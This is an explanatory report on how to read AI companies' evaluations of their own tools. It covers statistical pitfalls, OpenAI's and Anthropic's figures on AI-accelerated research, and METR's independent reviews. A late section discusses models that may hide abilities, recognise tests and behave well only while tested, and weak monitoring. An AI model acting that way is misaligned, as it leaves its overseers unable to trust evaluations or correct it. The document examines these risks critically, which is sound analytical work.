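Without the baseline, the loss would look much worse. Success with the tool falls by 45 points, from 80% to 35%, but success without it also falls by 30 points. Most of the drop occurs because the outside tasks are harder and the outsiders know less, which would have lowered their success with any tool.

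The split also depends on whether the tool's benefit is measured as a difference or a ratio. The makers succeed a third more often with the tool on both sets of tasks (80 ÷ 60 and 60 ÷ 45 are both about 1.33), so as a ratio, the change of tasks does not reduce the tool's benefit to them. Either scale is valid, but the makers should register which one they will use.

A team that can run only one study beyond its own people and tasks should usually have outsiders do outside tasks, because that is closest to what a buyer would experience. The mixed combinations, outsiders on the team's tasks and the team on outside tasks, are mainly useful for finding out what to fix.

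#### How many tasks it takes

Small benefits need far more tasks to detect. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates with and without the tool and *p* is their average, the number of tasks needed in each arm is about:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

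Detecting the makers' 20-point benefit takes about 82 tasks with the tool and 82 without. Detecting the outsiders' 5-point benefit takes about 1,380 of each. Both figures assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same project often succeed or fail together, so a real study may need more.

If the outsiders copied the makers' study with 82 tasks in each arm, they would fail to detect their own 5-point benefit about nine times in ten. Even if they measured exactly 5 points, the uncertainty range would run from about 9 points worse to 19 points better. That would barely rule out the makers' 20 points and certainly wouldn't show that the tool is useless. A small outside study that finds no significant benefit is therefore weak evidence about how much the tool helps, and its report should give the uncertainty range as well as whether the benefit was significant.

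Showing that the makers benefit more than outsiders do would also take many tasks, about 290 in each of four arms at these success rates. A team with only 50 outside tasks can still learn where newcomers get stuck, but it is unlikely to measure a developer effect.

### A disclosure statement

Readers can allow for a maker's involvement only if they know about it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, includes possible conflicts of interest among the minimum that evaluators should disclose. A general statement that the authors work for the company is a start, but it doesn't tell readers which parts of the study they controlled. The invented statement below covers the five roles, and authors can replace its details with their own:

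> Three of the four authors built the tool, and their employer sells it and paid for this study. Two customers supplied all 164 tasks. We fixed the list on 3 March, after our last change to the tool, and did not reword any request. Two authors ran the tool, each with eight months' experience of it, and nobody outside the company has repeated the runs. Two paid programmers from outside the company wrote the scoring criteria and scored the results without knowing which came from the tool. We registered the analysis before the first run. Our employer could comment on this paper but not block it. We report all 164 runs, including 11 that we abandoned and counted as failures. We had made 40 earlier trial runs, and their logs are public.

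## Reading AI companies' reports on their own use of AI

A disclosure statement of that kind would be most useful in reports where AI companies measure how much their models speed up their own research. These figures may matter more than those from any other self-hosted evaluation. If AI helps a company build better AI, the next model may help even more, and progress could become much faster than governments and the public expect.

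### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rates also varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users.

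OpenAI's researchers chose and worded these tasks to get real work done, not to test the agents. But they presumably kept back many other tasks that they expected an agent to fail, so the 46% is not the agents' success rate on all research tasks of that length.

The scoring raises more doubts. In OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI agent classified the tasks as successes or failures. OpenAI counted only tasks whose true outcome it could find, and left out those the classifier was uncertain about. If the November figures come from the same method, the size of the uncertain group matters. If that group was 200 tasks out of 1,000, the agents would have succeeded at 368 of the other 800, or 46%, but their success rate on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

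The two reports also define success differently. In September, OpenAI included successes with human help, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The November standard, "unaided", is stricter, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

#### When the mix of tasks changes

OpenAI's staff gave AI different tasks in October than in March. As The Rundown AI points out, better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise.

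In the example below, the agents do only two kinds of work. The October success rates for each kind and the totals in the bottom row match OpenAI's figures, and the rest is invented.

| | Share of tasks, March | Success, March | Share of tasks, October | Success, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 20% | 55% | 39% | 79% |
| Writing inference code | 80% | 15% | 61% | 25% |
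| All tasks | 100% | 23% | 100% | 46% |

If the staff had kept to March's mix of tasks, October's success rate would have been 0.20 × 79 + 0.80 × 25 ≈ 36%. So 13 points of the 23-point increase come from better agents, and the other 10 come from a higher share of easy tasks.

A change in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. Researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder problems, so its success rate could stay flat even as it improved. This could have happened at OpenAI, which reported in September that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length solves only part of the problem, because the lengths are estimates and two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the success rate for each kind of task in March and October, and recalculating October's overall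 rate with March's mix.

#### From success rates to time saved

A 46% success rate can save a lot of time or none. If *p* is the chance of success, *T* is how long the researcher would take to do the task, and *c* is how long the researcher spends on writing the request and checking the result, then the average saving is:

*pT* − *c*

This assumes that a failed attempt leaves nothing useful behind. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, delegation saves time only if writing the request and checking the result take less than about 83 minutes in total. The limit is 142 minutes at the 79% rate for monitoring and 45 minutes at the 25% rate for inference code. The researchers presumably have some sense of this and would not keep delegating work that they could do faster themselves, though METR's trial with experienced programmers showed that people can misjudge whether AI saves them time.

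OpenAI also publishes figures on how much its staff use agents. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median output from agents and chatbots in OpenAI's research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. Both figures measure activity, so they include the running time and output of agents that make no progress.

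In the September report, OpenAI says that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and that one team had stopped holding its help sessions. To OpenAI's knowledge, the questions had not moved to another channel run by people. This is a small observation, but it is harder to dismiss because it doesn't rely on researchers' opinions of AI, which could be biased in its favor. The decline suggests that agents now answer questions that colleagues used to answer, but it doesn't show how much faster research goes as a result.

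### What Anthropic's staff believe

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, published in December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. About half of the survey respondents had answered a notice in internal chat channels. The rest were among 207 people Anthropic contacted individually, 31% of whom replied.

On average, respondents said that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. According to a summary, *Anthropic Study* (2025), they also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Most felt able to "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

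In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff chose the tasks, ran the model and judged the benefit from memory. The first question was the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledged that employees may have overstated Claude's benefits because the survey was not anonymous. It also acknowledged that people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to answer, and that employees may have misremembered the previous year.

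The questionnaire also asked about use in bands of 20 percentage points, such as 20–40%. If Anthropic used the middle of each band to calculate its averages, the true averages of people's estimates could be up to 10 points higher or lower. The rise from 28% to 59% is too large for this to explain. But both figures come from one survey, so the rise is the difference between people's estimates of their current use and their memories of earlier use. Someone who had joined Anthropic six months before the survey would also have been comparing their use there with their use at a previous employer.

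The extra work suggests that the gain in value was smaller than the 50% gain in output. If 59% of work involved Claude and 27% of that was extra, then about 16% of all work was extra. For a person whose output rose from 100 units to 150, about 24 of the 50 additional units would come from tasks that had not seemed worth doing before. This estimate is very rough, since it treats shares of work as shares of output.

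#### Larger numbers from later surveys

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its power users reported larger gains than before, with productivity doubling at the median and more than tripling on average. In a post that wunan shared on the forum LessWrong, Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated, but objected that Anthropic had offered very little evidence to rule out a dramatic speed-up of AI research.

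A later survey put the productivity gain from a newer model, Mythos, at about fourfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asks Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it. Redwood would also accept Anthropic dropping such surveys from its reports if the company doesn't think they mean much.

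These surveys do not form a trend line, because a survey of power users will give a higher figure than a survey of all engineers even if nothing has changed. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions unreliably.

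Even an accurate report of faster coding would not be a report of faster research. In a discussion of a model by Kwa, a researcher at METR, one commenter works through the case where coding takes half of a researcher's time and every result needs the same proportions of coding and other work. If *f* is the share of time spent on coding and *k* is how many times faster it becomes, the overall gain is:

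1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

With *f* = 0.5, coding eight times faster makes research about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Researchers could exceed this limit if faster coding let them replace some of their other work, for instance by running ten experiments instead of thinking about which one to run.

By August 2026, Anthropic had a measure that did not depend on staff surveys. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude produces some of the ratings. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the figure would be too high. This bias could explain the whole rise only if it grew much larger between February and August, which is possible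 if Anthropic changed the model that did the rating.

### Trials that companies ran on their own tools

None of these figures comes from a randomised trial, though technology companies ran such trials on earlier tools. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, some of whom worked at GitHub and its owner Microsoft, paid 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub's Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, finished 55.8% faster, with an uncertainty range from 21% to 89%. A year later, Google ran a randomised trial on its own engineers.

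In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The companies randomly gave some of them access to Copilot, and the developers continued their normal work. Access raised the number of pull requests by about 26%, with a range from roughly 6% to 46%.

Random assignment makes such a comparison trustworthy inside the company. Skilled and unskilled programmers, and people who love or hate AI, are about equally likely to end up in either group, so these differences can't systematically favour the tool. But random assignment doesn't show whether the result holds outside the conditions both groups share. If everyone in the trial writes a small program from scratch, the result applies to small programs written from scratch. Adding another 10,000 participants would make the estimate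 more precise but no more relevant to a bank with 30-year-old software.

METR's 2025 trial bears this out, since experienced programmers took longer with newer tools on large projects they already knew.

AI companies would probably struggle to run such a trial now, as METR did in its follow-up, because many of their staff might refuse to work without AI. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. Because the trade was hypothetical, the answer is better evidence of the staff's enthusiasm than of the agents' value, but it suggests that many would dislike being randomly assigned to work without the agents. A company could still randomise something smaller, such as which of two models a researcher gets for each task.

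### When the company's own staff are the right sample

When the question is how fast a company's own research is going, the usual complaint against self-hosted evaluation, that the makers and their tasks are unrepresentative, doesn't apply. At OpenAI, the people whose speed matters are its own researchers, and the relevant work is what they delegate to agents. If they get more out of the agents than a stranger would, because they know the agents well or can ask the person who built them, that skill is part of what the company needs to measure. A trial with outside programmers on outside code would not measure the speed of the company's own research.

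Outsiders also can't observe most of this work. Without the companies' reports, the public would have to infer the pace of AI research from the models that companies choose to release, and would learn of a sudden acceleration months late.

AI companies have reasons to report low figures as well as high ones. A high figure may impress customers and investors, but it may also show that a company has reached a danger level defined in its own safety policy, or strengthen the case for regulation. Readers therefore can't assume that every figure is inflated, as they might with an advertisement.

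However, generous scoring and faulty memory remain problems even when the sample is right. The best check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

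METR looked at how quickly Anthropic's successive models improved on an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than asking staff whether they felt faster. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

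This is better evidence than a survey because it measures improvement in models, which is what the research is meant to produce. It is still fragile, because other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. There was also no control group, so the 80% is a judgement about causes that the benchmark scores alone can't support. METR was confident only that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

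| Evidence | Who chose the tasks | Who ran the model | Who scored | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's success rates | Its researchers, for their own work | The same researchers | Probably an AI classifier | Agents finished more of the tasks that staff chose to delegate in October than in March |
| Anthropic's 2025 survey | Its staff, for their own work | The same staff | The same staff, from memory | Staff who replied believed that Claude helped them more than it had a year earlier |
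| Anthropic's "led by Claude" index | Its staff, for their own work | The same staff | Partly Claude | By Anthropic's own measure, Claude took on a much larger share of research work between February and August |
| METR's assessment | Anthropic, through its benchmark index | Anthropic | Benchmarks, with METR's analysis | Anthropic's models probably improved faster than before on well-specified tasks |

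### Whether customers will gain as much

Companies use these findings to sell AI. In *The work now within reach*, OpenAI argues that more capable models let customers take on work that was previously impractical, such as fixing a process that used to need too much of a specialist's time. It then cites its own team as an example, repeating the report that its researchers write code faster and run more experiments.

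The example shows that one group of people found more work worth doing, but not that customers would. OpenAI's staff are a poor sample for this question, for almost all the same reasons that they suited the earlier one. They work on the kind of software that their agents' developers know best, and they can complain to those developers in person. They also probably pay less attention to cost than a customer would. The Rundown AI reports that the median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, which few employers would spend on AI for one employee.

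Computing power can also be a bottleneck. OpenAI says its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but also that the computing power available to them had grown significantly since 2025. A customer who buys the agent doesn't get the extra computing power. Some customers may still gain more than OpenAI does, for example if their work is mostly tasks that agents do well, but they would have to measure the gain on their own work to find out.

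### A safety conclusion that may be right on weak evidence

AI companies also evaluate how dangerous their own models are. One section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) examines the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged this risk low. It had also built the models, chosen and run most of the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to publish.

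METR reviewed that section in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

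These two judgements are compatible. Suppose a reviewer already thinks there is a 95% chance that the risk is low, because the models are probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A company's tests then come out well. If such results would appear 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the risk is high falls only from 5% to about 4.2%:

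P(high | good results) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.042

The reviewer agrees with the company, but almost entirely because of what the reviewer already believed. If a dangerous model would pass the tests only 10% of the time, the same good results would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%, rather than 4.2%. That difference might not matter for a coding tool, but it matters a great deal when the risk is a catastrophe. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the agreement might not last. As models become more capable, the reviewer's initial 95% confidence that a model is safe will fall, and weak tests will not make up for it.

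A dangerous model might pass, partly because of limitations that Anthropic itself lists. It says its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that can tell it is being tested could behave well only during the test. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude might catch real mistakes, but its approval is little evidence that Claude can be trusted.

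#### What the reviewer was allowed to see

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the argument but not collect their own evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. According to METR, Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not alter any conclusion.

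Even this limited access let METR see examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's public and private reports also differed on how much AI had sped up research. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR had access to that version and much other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"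 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, it again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish. This gives METR far more technical and managerial independence than a reviewer who receives only a finished document.

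Readers don't automatically get the same access, however. Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information from the assessment of research speed that METR published three weeks later, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, but METR depends on AI companies for access, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges it could lose access in future if it criticises their redactions.
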